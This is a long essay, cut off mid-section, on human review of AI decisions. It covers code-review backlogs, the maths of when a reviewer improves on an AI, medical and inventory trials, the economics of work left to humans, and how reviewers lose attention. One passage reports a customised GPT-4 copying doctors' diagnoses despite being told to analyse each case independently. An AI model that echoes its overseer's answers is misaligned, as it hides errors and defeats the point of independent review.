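In *The Final Bottleneck*, the programmer Armin Ronacher describes what happens when code arrives faster than people can review it. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting. Some become too outdated to merge, and their contributors may lose interest. A bigger queue only delays the problem, so a project has to take in fewer pull requests or process them faster.

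Pi, another open-source project, limits incoming work by automatically closing pull requests from people its maintainers do not already trust and sometimes taking "vacations" from accepting contributions. This protects the maintainers' time but also turns away newcomers with good fixes. A benefit office cannot refuse applications from strangers. It could limit the system to 500 drafts a day, the most its ten caseworkers can judge at 8 minutes each, but on days with more applications than that, some people would wait longer for a decision.

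The alternative, which Ronacher calls "giving in", is to let machines write and review the code while people approve the results in the morning without much thought. The company that He and colleagues studied partly did this, using AI reviewers and automatic approval for many changes, but people still reviewed about two-thirds of pull requests. Organisations can reach this point in small steps, each of which relieves a real backlog.

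Ronacher resists giving in because he thinks machines cannot be accountable. Someone who understands the software has to answer for it, so he expects to remain the bottleneck for as long as he is responsible. He admits this could change if responsibility moved from individuals to organisations, citing the textile industry as a precedent. Once cloth came from factories, the individual weaver no longer answered for a bad piece, and the factory replaced it. A benefit office could also accept responsibility as an institution and compensate people it wrongly refused. But without a caseworker's review, it would depend largely on applicants' appeals to find its mistakes.

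## When AI alone does better than a person working with AI

Removing a caseworker's review of an AI system's decisions makes an office's decisions worse only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces by overruling the system when it is right. As the system improves, there are fewer mistakes for her to correct and more correct decisions she could wrongly overrule.

### How good a reviewer has to be

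Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that she spoils. Then

$$\text{team accuracy} = a + (1-a)\,c - a f$$

The team beats the AI alone only if (1 − a)c is greater than af.

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. A caseworker reviews them all, corrects 40 of the 100 wrong decisions (40%), and makes 45 of the 900 right ones wrong (5%). The office ends up with 895 right decisions, five fewer than the system would have made alone. She is eight times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one, but the total still falls because the system makes nine times as many right decisions as wrong ones. Her override rate, the share of decisions she changes, is 8.5%, which looks like careful work whether or not the changes are right.

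Rearranging the condition gives the ratio she has to reach:

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

| AI's accuracy | c/f must exceed | If she corrects 40% of errors, she must spoil less than |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 13.3% of right answers |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

If an AI makes the right decision 99% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 40% of its errors fixes 4 decisions in 1,000. To do better than the AI alone, she can wrongly change at most 3 of the 990 correct decisions.

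Even a competent caseworker can fail this test. Suppose she would get 85% of cases right by herself, the system gets 90%, every decision is a yes or a no, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases, they disagree 220 times. She is right in 85 of those and the system in 135. The office gets 850 cases right if she always follows her own view and 900 if she always defers to the system. It would get 985 if she could tell which disagreements she was right about.

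Complementarity could add at most those 85 extra cases here. They exist only because she and the system make mistakes on different cases, and she can gain them only if she recognises when she knows better than the system. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes her miss some of them. Overconfidence makes the office lose some of the 135.

The formula counts all mistakes equally, but an office might want to give some more weight than others. If the errors she corrects are wrongful refusals that leave families without income, and the ones she introduces are small overpayments, her 40 corrections may easily outweigh her 45 mistakes. If a wrongful refusal does twice as much harm as an overpayment, the ratio she needs at 90% accuracy falls from 9 to 4.5.

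### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare very different tasks, they expressed the 370 resulting effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

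Teams of people and AI did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, so in the experiments where the AI was better, the weaker partner usually decided.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. The AI alone was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI. It was also 73% accurate at identifying birds, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI reached 90%.

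These figures put limits on c and f. The hotel-review team finished 4 points below the AI, so the participants must have spoiled more than 5% of the AI's right answers, even if they corrected none of its errors. The bird team gained 17 of a possible 27 points over the AI, so the participants must have corrected at least 63% of its errors.

Results also varied by kind of task. In decision tasks, where participants chose from fixed options, teams did worse than the better partner working alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, they did somewhat better (g = 0.19). That gain is based on only 34 effects and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that creative work involves a lot of routine filling-in, which AI does well. It may also matter that someone improving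 a draft can add a paragraph and keep the rest, whereas someone deciding a case can correct the AI only by replacing its answer.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22) but too uncertain to support a conclusion.

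The results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular office. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and none of them used the language models that people work with now.

### Doctors working with language models

Much of the later evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Some had only their usual reference sources, and others also had GPT-4. The median score was 2 points higher for physicians with GPT-4 (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

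One suggested explanation was that the physicians did not know how to get good answers from the model. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested a version of GPT-4 customised to work as a colleague. It made its own diagnosis, listed where this agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticised both. Seventy doctors used it on the same cases as in the earlier trial, with the same scoring scheme. In one group the AI gave its opinion first, and in the other the doctor did.

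| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, ordinary GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87–90% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87–90% |

The customised system clearly helped, but some of the improvement over the earlier trial may come from participants' experience with AI, since 32% of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% of the later ones. The paper gives the score for the AI alone as 90% in its summary and 87% in its results. Either way, the gap between the AI and the teams was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that they were equal, because the graders scored only 30 of the AI's answers.

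Neither group of doctors outscored the AI, and one reason may be that the AI copied them. In a sample of cases, its list contained all three of a doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had her answers and 3% of the time when it did not. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently first. An AI that repeats a doctor's diagnoses can't correct them, and its agreement may make her more confident in a mistake.

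*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) used cases based on real requests for advice from primary-care doctors to specialists. In a randomised study, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six patients: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. The score rewarded appropriate recommendations and penalised omissions and harmful advice, with more weight on serious errors. Doctors scored higher with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but lower than the leading models did alone.

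Many of the doctors made little use of GPT-5.4. Some never consulted it, and those who did had an average of 1.8 exchanges with it per case. They often left its appropriate recommendations out of their treatment plans. If they had added everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and what GPT-5.4 produced in those conversations, so the doctors had thought of useful things that it missed. Combining ideas is easier in a treatment plan than in a yes-or-no decision because a plan is a list, and a doctor can add the AI's ideas without deleting her own.

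Wu and colleagues also had AI models review one another's plans. This did not always help, and the gains depended on a strong final reviewer. Teams of models from different companies did better than teams of models from a single company. AI reviewers, like human ones, seem to need both to be skilled and to make different mistakes from the planner.

The gap was wider in *RareLens*, a study of a system that combines several language models to recognise and manage rare diseases. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 23 physicians 1,287 past cases, including 371 that involved a rare disease. To succeed on a case, the physician or system had to be right at every stage from first suspicion to prognosis. The system alone succeeded on 21.3% of the rare cases, physicians using it on 10.0%, and unaided physicians on 0.8%.

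Requiring success at every stage magnifies the differences. Someone who is right 70% of the time at each of five stages gets all five right 17% of the time. At the first stage alone, the system flagged 78% of the rare cases, AI-assisted physicians flagged 57%, and unaided physicians flagged 37%.

Chen and colleagues report that at this stage the system's advice led physicians to correct 49.8% of their wrong answers and to change 7.3% of their right answers to wrong ones. These rates resemble c and f but measure the opposite direction, the AI's effect on the physicians' answers. They therefore explain why physicians improved with the AI's help, but they don't measure how often physicians improved on the AI's answers.

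Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed two studies, one of chest X-rays and one of melanoma, in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI. If a clinician gives a probability p, and y is 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for one without, her score is

$$1 - (p-y)^2$$

In each of six settings, with 8,723 readings in total, clinicians assisted by AI scored higher on average than unaided clinicians but lower than the AI alone. On this scale, a clinician who estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who has it scores 0.96.

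In the melanoma study, clinicians closed about 80% of the gap between themselves and the AI when they saw its prediction, and 68% when they also saw explanations. In the four chest X-ray settings, clinicians closed less than half of the gap. The six settings come from only two studies, so they are not independent confirmations, and reading test cases differs from treating patients. Still, the results match the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found where the AI was stronger.

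Khosravi and Huo also point out that a hospital can see this pattern only if it redoes some cases with the clinician or the AI alone. They propose redoing more cases for whichever comparison is harder to settle. In simulations where the team did beat both partners and one comparison was much closer than the other, their method confirmed the team's advantage in 77% of runs, compared with 65% for a standard method. When the comparisons were equally difficult, the standard method did better, confirming the advantage in 44% of runs compared with 39% for theirs.

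Even the largest trials of medical AI can leave open whether AI alone would do better than a doctor working with it. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. This is strong evidence that AI helps radiologists find cancers. But the trial had no group whose scans the AI read alone, so it can't show what the radiologists added.

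### Teams that beat both partners

Some teams do outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants in a classroom experiment managed a product's stock. They decided how much to order in each period, knowing that unsold goods cost money to store and that empty shelves lose sales. They could see a standard ordering formula's recommendation and, in some rounds, a language model's recommendation with its reasons.

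| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| The formula | 0.376 |
| A person who sees the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| A language model that sees the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| A person who sees both recommendations | 0.534 |
| A language model that sees the formula's recommendation, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

People who had recommendations from both the formula and the language model earned about 10% more than the better of the two alternatives, people with only the formula and the model without a person. This runs against the pattern in the earlier experiments, because the model was slightly stronger than the people. However, the people in that comparison had the formula's help.

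The participants and the model had similar strengths, such as recognising that demand had shifted or that swimwear sells in summer. They complemented each other because they did not always miss the same signals. For example, participants stepped in when the model failed to detect that an order had gone missing. Participants also saw the result of each order before placing the next, so they could learn when the model was going wrong.

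Keeping control of individual orders also mattered. When participants could give only general guidance every four periods, the model did no better than alone. Baek and colleagues caution that stronger models or a better way of passing on instructions could change this result.

An average gain does not prove that any single person benefited from teamwork. If weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it, the team's average could beat both partners' averages even though nobody did better than both the AI and their own solo result. Baek and colleagues could not observe one person playing the same game both with and without the model. They proved instead that

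$$P(\text{a person benefits}) \ge \max_t \left[F_a(t) - F_b(t)\right]$$

Here F<sub>a</sub>(t) is the share of people for whom the better of their own solo score and the AI's score is at most t, and F<sub>b</sub>(t) is the share who score at most t with the AI's help. If F<sub>a</sub>(t) is 70% and F<sub>b</sub>(t) is 20% at some score t, then at least half of people must have gained from collaborating, compared with the better of the two solo scores. In the experiment, this minimum share was between 30% and 60%, depending on the product. The average gain per person was statistically clear for only one of the three products, so many participants may have gained little and some may have lost.

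Khosravi and Huo cite CentaurEval, a coding benchmark designed for collaboration. AI agents alone passed 0.67% of its tests, people alone passed 18.89%, and the two together passed 31.11%. When an AI is this weak at a task, almost any correction helps, because c/f only has to exceed about 0.007. These results show that an AI that nearly always fails alone can still be useful to a person, but we can't infer much from them about tasks that AI already does well.

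### Does practice make people better partners?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the early experiments gave people no chance to learn how to use the AI. They re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. The typical experiment was one session of 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with this feedback.

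With feedback, teams did slightly better than the stronger partner alone (g = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people who never learn the outcome cannot find out that it misled them.

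This evidence is only suggestive. The figure for explanations with feedback is based on 24 effects and could also be zero. None of the experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback, so the experiments that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Learning can also improve a team without making the person's contribution positive. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had data on each task, participants learned to side with an AI that was better than they were, if they had useful signals to learn from. That lowers f, because they spoil fewer of the AI's right answers. But someone who learns only to defer can at best match the AI. To beat it, she has to see enough of its mistakes to learn where it goes wrong, and a very accurate AI makes few.

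### What the trials leave out

The medical trials mostly gave the doctor and the AI the same written information. In practice, a doctor decides what to ask, examines the patient and may notice that he is more breathless than he admits. A caseworker can likewise phone an applicant whose form makes no sense. Having information the AI lacks makes a person's mistakes differ from the system's, which complementarity requires. In the chest X-ray settings, clinicians who saw the patient's history trailed the AI by less than those who did not, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The advantage may also be temporary, because the AI can use the information once someone has written it down.

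The way researchers decide which answers count as correct in a trial can favour one side. Wu and colleagues built their scoring lists from options that eight language models had generated and specialists then rated, so a doctor might get no credit for a good option that none of the models had generated. Their automated grader also tended to mark advice as missing when a plan only implied it. Wu and colleagues suggest that doctors may not have seen counselling and follow-up as part of the task. Some of the AI's lead may therefore reflect fuller answers rather than better judgement.

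A trial with six or even a hundred cases provides little evidence about a disaster that happens once in a thousand. People often justify human review by pointing to such disasters, and preventing one could outweigh many small mistakes by the reviewer. But unaided physicians in *RareLens* missed almost two-thirds of the rare diseases, which is a reason not to assume that a reviewer would prevent the disaster. She probably has a better chance when a case is unlike anything in the AI's training data than when it is merely uncommon in her own practice.

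An AI that outscores a person working with AI may still be unsafe to use alone. Wu and colleagues found that directly following a model's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, mostly because the models left something out. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

The people in the trials were new to the tools and often ignored good advice. Doctors who had used one system for a year and seen how their patients fared might do better. But the simplest way for them to improve is to accept more of the AI's recommendations, and a doctor who accepts all of them adds nothing to its accuracy. She improves on the AI only if she can pick out its wrong recommendations, and a better model makes fewer of them. In chess, teams of people and engines lost their early advantage over engines alone.

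## What the remaining human work is worth

A person is most likely to improve a result by doing a step that machines do badly. That step may be a small part of the job, such as phoning an applicant whose form makes no sense. As machines take over the work around it, it can become more valuable, and the person who does it may earn more. But her employer then has more to gain from a machine that could do it.

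### The O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) models production in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. Kremer named the model after the O-ring, a rubber seal that failed in the cold and caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart shortly after launch in January 1986. The Scaffold's *The work that remains* explains that the qualities of the steps multiply rather than add up.

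Suppose a benefit case takes ten steps, any mistake spoils the decision, and mistakes at different steps are independent. Nine steps belong to machines, each with a chance q of going right. The caseworker does the tenth, an interview with the applicant. If she improves from 95% to 99% reliability, the chance of a flawless case rises by

$$(0.99 - 0.95) \times q^9$$

This comes to 2.5 percentage points when each machine step is 95% reliable, and 3.7 points when each is 99% reliable. Her better interviews make more difference when the machines are more reliable, because the machines then spoil fewer of the cases she handled well. Kremer used this logic, with skilled colleagues in place of reliable machines, to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together and why small differences in skill can lead to large differences in pay.

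The gain is just as large if the improvement comes from a machine. Suppose a flawless case is worth $100 more to the office than a spoiled one, and each of the other nine steps is 99% reliable. If the caseworker is 99% reliable and the best interviewing machine is 95% reliable, she can charge about $3.70 a case more than the machine costs. If their reliabilities are reversed, she has to charge about $3.70 less than the machine to keep the work. If each of the other steps were 95% reliable, the difference would be only about $2.50 either way.

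*The Remainder Effect* (Bessen, Denk and Meng, 2022) found signs in job advertisements that automation can make the remaining human work more valuable. After automating, employers asked for more of the detailed skills that strongly affect pay. The study predates today's language models, and advertisements show what employers want, which may differ from what they end up paying for.

In the O-ring model, better machines make the work of people who do a step themselves more valuable, but they leave reviewers with fewer mistakes to correct. A reviewer who catches 40% of the cases spoiled by the nine machine steps rescues 15 of every 100 cases when each step is 95% reliable, but only 3 or 4 when each is 99% reliable. The same improvement raises the value of the interviewer's skill by almost half.

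### Baumol's cost disease

William Baumol described a related effect on costs in 1967, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of human work, and the players cannot become more productive without spoiling the music. Factory workers produce more every year, so their employers can afford to pay them more. Orchestras have to raise pay too, or musicians will leave for other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

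The human share of a product's cost can also grow without any pay rise. Suppose an insurance company spends $100 to assess a claim, half on an assessor's time and half on software and computing. If the cost of software and computing falls by 90%, the total falls to $55, and the assessor's $50 becomes 91% of it.

This can be good for the assessor. The company was willing to spend $100 and now spends $55, so it could nearly double her pay without being worse off. If nobody else can do her part, she is in a strong position to bargain for some of the $45 it saves. Cheaper assessments may also lead the company to investigate claims it used to approve without checking, which means more work for assessors.

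Removing her would still save only $50 a claim. But a competitor that managed without her could once have cut its costs by half at most, and could now cut them by up to 91%. Any success she has also increases the incentive to replace her. If she negotiates her pay up to $80 a claim, replacing her saves $80, and if the number of claims triples, so does the total saving.

Baumol's musicians could also take other jobs, so orchestras had to match factory pay. If AI does most of the work in other industries too, employers may not have to compete for the assessor, and the people AI displaces may compete for her job.

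### Pay while automation is partial

Recent economic models apply these ideas to AI. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* adds the worker's time to Kremer's model. A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among her tasks, so when a machine takes one over, she can spend longer on the rest and do them better.

For example, suppose a caseworker spends 4 minutes on each of ten steps, gets each right 95% of the time, and halves her error rate whenever she has twice as long. Once machines take over five of the steps, she has 8 minutes for each of the others and gets them right 97.5% of the time. A machine that is right 97% of the time would have done any of the steps better than she did before, but would do the remaining ones worse than she does now. If she keeps only one step and spends all 40 minutes on it, a machine would have to be right more than about 99.5% of the time to improve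 on her work.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when only some of their tasks are automated. According to their summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), common measures that count how many of a job's tasks AI could do will therefore overstate job losses when the tasks depend on one another. They also find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together or none at all, even if the machines improve gradually.

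Quality improves only if the worker keeps the time she saves. If her office uses that time to take on more cases, she has no extra minutes for the interview. The ten caseworkers who have to see 10,000 drafts a day have less time for judgement than before the system arrived, so they get none of this benefit.

An employer may also automate a task because the worker enjoys it. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026) points out that an hourly contract can require a minimum amount of time on a dull task but cannot stop a worker from spending longer than the firm wants on an enjoyable one. Automating the enjoyable task prevents this. A caseworker who likes talking to applicants could have her interviews automated for this reason, even if she is good at them.

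Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, extend the argument to the whole economy. They call essential tasks "weak links" and combine them in a formula that, in its simplest version, is

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}, \quad \sigma < 1$$

Y is total output, Y<sub>i</sub> is the amount of task i that gets done, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for too little of another. If σ is one half and 10 units of each of ten tasks get done, output is 1. If machines then do unlimited amounts of nine tasks while people still do 10 units of the last, output rises only to 10. Amdahl's law gives the same tenfold limit for a human share of one-tenth.

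Jones and Tonetti estimate that in the United States, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kind of task. They also estimate that most of the benefit came from automating more tasks. If private business had automated no more tasks after 1950, the country would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) up to 2023. They estimated which tasks firms automated each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic", and they label the paper's numbers preliminary.

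In the simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only when machines take over the last weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) likewise argues that growth speeds up substantially only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links, because until then people must still decide, for example, which hypothesis to test.

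*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers, largely because the blogger expects automation to happen sooner. If it does, people whose jobs are weak links will keep their advantage for fewer years.

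### When AI takes a step that people do better

An employer may automate a step of a job before any machine can do it as well as a person. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A firm can give AI a single step and have a worker check the output, or give it a chain of neighbouring steps and have her check only the last step's output. Either way, she asks the AI to try again until it succeeds.

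If a single step takes t minutes to check and the AI succeeds with probability q, the expected cost is t/q minutes. For a chain, it is the time needed to check the last step, divided by the chance that every step succeeds:

$$\text{cost of a chain} = \frac{t_{\text{last}}}{q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_{\text{last}}}$$

Here is their worked example, with steps from a benefit office added for illustration.

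| Step | Minutes by hand | Minutes to check one AI attempt | AI's success rate | Expected minutes with AI on this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting the records | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Interpreting the applicant's statement | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Writing the letter | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the caseworker should collect the records and interpret the statement, and the AI should write the letter. This takes 35.4 minutes. If the AI instead does all three steps and she checks only the letter, the expected time is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The AI is bad at interpreting statements, but it should still do that step because it saves so much time on the records. If the caseworker interpreted the statement herself, someone would have to check the records separately.

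This result requires the caseworker to recognise every failure when she reads the letter. The chain goes wrong on about three attempts in four, so even if she caught 90% of the failures, more than a fifth of the letters she accepted would be wrong. A misread statement can produce a fluent letter, and she has 4 minutes to notice the error. The chain looks much less attractive once the office counts those mistakes, but a manager who measures only minutes per case won't see them.

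Demirer and colleagues assume that wages depend on the skills a job requires, so chains also affect pay. After AI takes over the first two steps, the office needs someone who can check letters, but it may no longer need to pay for someone who can interpret an odd statement. The researchers leave open whether jobs will become broader or narrower, because AI makes it cheaper both for one person to cover many tasks and for several people to pass work between them.

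The change can come suddenly. In another of their examples, with one step that is hard for AI and one that is easy, the firm uses no AI until the AI's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches 0.5. From there to about 0.92, AI does only the easy step, and above that it does both. Someone responsible for the hard step could watch AI improve for years with no effect on her part of the job, then lose that part after one more small improvement.

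Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in practice by combining a US government database of about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations with records of which tasks people use Anthropic's Claude for. The database does not give the order of tasks within a job, so they had a language model infer it. They also used 525 business processes, such as procurement, whose steps practitioners had written down in sequence.

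Tasks done with AI clustered. The average unbroken run was 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 steps in the business processes. Both are short, but longer than the runs produced by shuffling the same tasks at random. When similar tasks were compared across occupations, people were about 11 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they used it for the task just before, and the same held for the task just after. The difference shrank to between 4 and 6 points in stricter comparisons between similar occupations or activities. In those comparisons, using AI for a task two places away made no clear difference.

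The model also predicts that people will use AI less when the tasks suited to it are scattered through a job. Demirer and colleagues found this in the business processes but could not detect it in the occupations. The order of steps is more reliable in the business processes, but the researchers had to guess which of those steps people use AI for, by matching each to the most similar task in the government database.

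These results are associations and don't prove that chaining causes the pattern. Neighbouring tasks may resemble each other, or someone who has Claude open for one task may keep using it for the next. The data also don't show whether a person would have done a particular task better. They support the idea that AI use spreads to neighbouring tasks, but only the model supports the more worrying claim that AI takes over work people do better.

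### Is checking the scarce skill?

If AI completes more and longer chains of tasks, checking them could become the most valuable human work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do practically any intellectual work), Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that it will. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing improves, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience.

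| | A person can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

They expect the runaway risk zone to grow because AI agents are moving to longer tasks faster than people can learn to check them. They think the people who earn well will be those who can certify results and accept liability for them.

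A firm may still decide not to pay for checking. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of benefit decisions wrong, and each mistake costs the office $50 to correct and costs the applicant $300. A full check costs $20 and catches every mistake. Checking saves the office an average of $5 a decision, so the office loses $15 on each check. Applicants would save an average of $30 a decision, but the office chooses whether to check. Catalini and colleagues call unverified deployment "privately rational" in situations like this, and they recommend liability rules that make firms pay for the harm. If the office had to compensate applicants, each $20 check would save it an average of $35.

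Better AI weakens this case for checking. If the error rate falls to 5%, a check prevents only $17.50 of harm on average, and even an office that pays for all its mistakes would stop checking. Catalini and colleagues expect checking to become more valuable because agents will take on work where mistakes cost more and are harder to see. That is plausible for an agent that runs a company's accounts for a month, but less so for a benefit letter, because writing one remains the same task however good the system becomes.

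Economists also disagree about whether judgement will remain a human contribution. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models AI as a tool that replaces skill at carrying out work and may or may not make good judgement more valuable. Catalini and colleagues reply that agents that plan and act by themselves increasingly exercise judgement too. The same objection applies to their theory, since an AI system that can judge might also be able to verify. They warn that an AI checker may miss the same errors as the system it checks. This is a good reason for caution now, but it does not show that human checking will always be necessary.

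### Does any essential task stay human?

These models differ most on how the process ends. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that machines can eventually do all valuable work with enough computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. It divides work into bottleneck work, which must expand or become ever more expensive if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, which can stay the same size without slowing growth. Energy production and science may be bottlenecks, while hospitality and literature may be supplementary.

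Under those assumptions, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. People can still do some of it, but their wages cannot exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If replacing an hour of a caseworker's time takes computing that could otherwise produce $40 of goods, she earns at most $40 an hour, even in an economy a hundred times as rich. Supplementary work can remain entirely human, but its wages are limited in a similar way, because employers would automate it if they rose too high. As the economy grows and wages do not, labour's share of total income approaches zero.

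Restrepo argues that AGI would not make workers as a group poorer than they were before, because they could always separate from the rest of the economy and produce as they used to. Competitive wages therefore cannot add up to less than workers would earn that way. He acknowledges that this argument fails if they also need land or energy, for which they would have to compete with the machines. Even if the argument holds, individual workers can lose a great deal.

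A worker's pay can rise for years before it falls. While machines can do everything around her task but not the task itself, she earns a premium because her skill is scarce. If computing power is already plentiful when researchers work out how to automate that task, her wage drops at once to the cost of the computing that replaces her. The rising pay that Gans and Goldfarb describe and Restrepo's wage ceiling can therefore both apply to the same person at different times.

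In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) reaches a different conclusion by changing one assumption. He supposes that machines can never do some essential physical task. This builds on Moravec's paradox, the observation that calculation is easy for computers but physical skills such as walking and handling objects are very hard. Using a standard formula in which output depends on mental and physical work with weights of 1 − β and β, he finds that labour keeps a share β of income however much computing power grows.

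Labour keeps a lasting share in Bara's model only if the physical task can never be automated. A very high computing requirement only delays automation. In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of human physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of mental work, and computing power grows by 22% a year. Machines take over the mental work after about 12 years and the physical work after about 92, when labour's share falls to zero. If computing power doubled every year instead, the physical work would follow the mental work after only 23 years. Restrepo's model already allows some tasks to need much more computing than others, so Bara's lasting share comes entirely from the assumption that the physical task can never be automated.

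None of this protects a caseworker, whose work is mostly mental. Her decisions could stay with humans if a law reserved them for people or if applicants insisted on a person. Restrepo doubts that such preferences would last if machines were much better. He asks whether anyone would keep sick children from a superior AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". But if someone wants a human being as such, no amount of computing can provide one, so his ceiling on wages would not apply to that work. Pay could keep rising with the economy if the work were also a bottleneck.

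Work that people reserve for themselves can pay well even if it doesn't improve the result. Suppose the law requires a caseworker to sign every benefit decision, but her review no longer makes the decisions more accurate. She may still be able to command a high salary because no decision letter can go out without her signature. The higher her salary, the more reason the office has to ask the legislature to drop the requirement.

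## How reviewers lose attention and skill

A caseworker who must by law sign every decision usually begins by reading the files. If she stops, it will probably be through small steps that each seem reasonable at the time.

Suppose a reviewer spends 8 minutes on each of 50 drafts a day and catches every mistake. How often she finds one depends on how often the system makes one.

| System's accuracy | Mistakes among her 50 daily drafts | Checking time per mistake found |
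|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 a day | 80 minutes |
| 99% | 1 every two days | 2 working days |
| 99.9% | 1 every twenty days | 20 working days |

With the 99% system, a colleague who approves all 50 drafts unread makes no mistakes on three days out of five, and he finishes work on time. She starts reading the system's summary first and opening the file only if something looks odd, which takes 2 minutes instead of 8. She sees no bad results, because some wrongly refused applicants never appeal, and those who do may wait months for a ruling that she never sees.

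The reviewer now relies on summaries and misses whatever they leave out, so fewer drafts look odd to her and she opens fewer files. After two years, she has had little practice in weighing conflicting evidence. When a refusal bothers her, she signs it anyway because she has only a vague doubt to set against the system's four paragraphs of reasons.

This caseworker is hypothetical. Researchers have mostly studied the steps separately, and the evidence that reviewers lose attention is stronger than the evidence that they lose skill.

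### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar decline among people who supervise automated industrial plants. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that designers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable. They then leave the operators the tasks they could not automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

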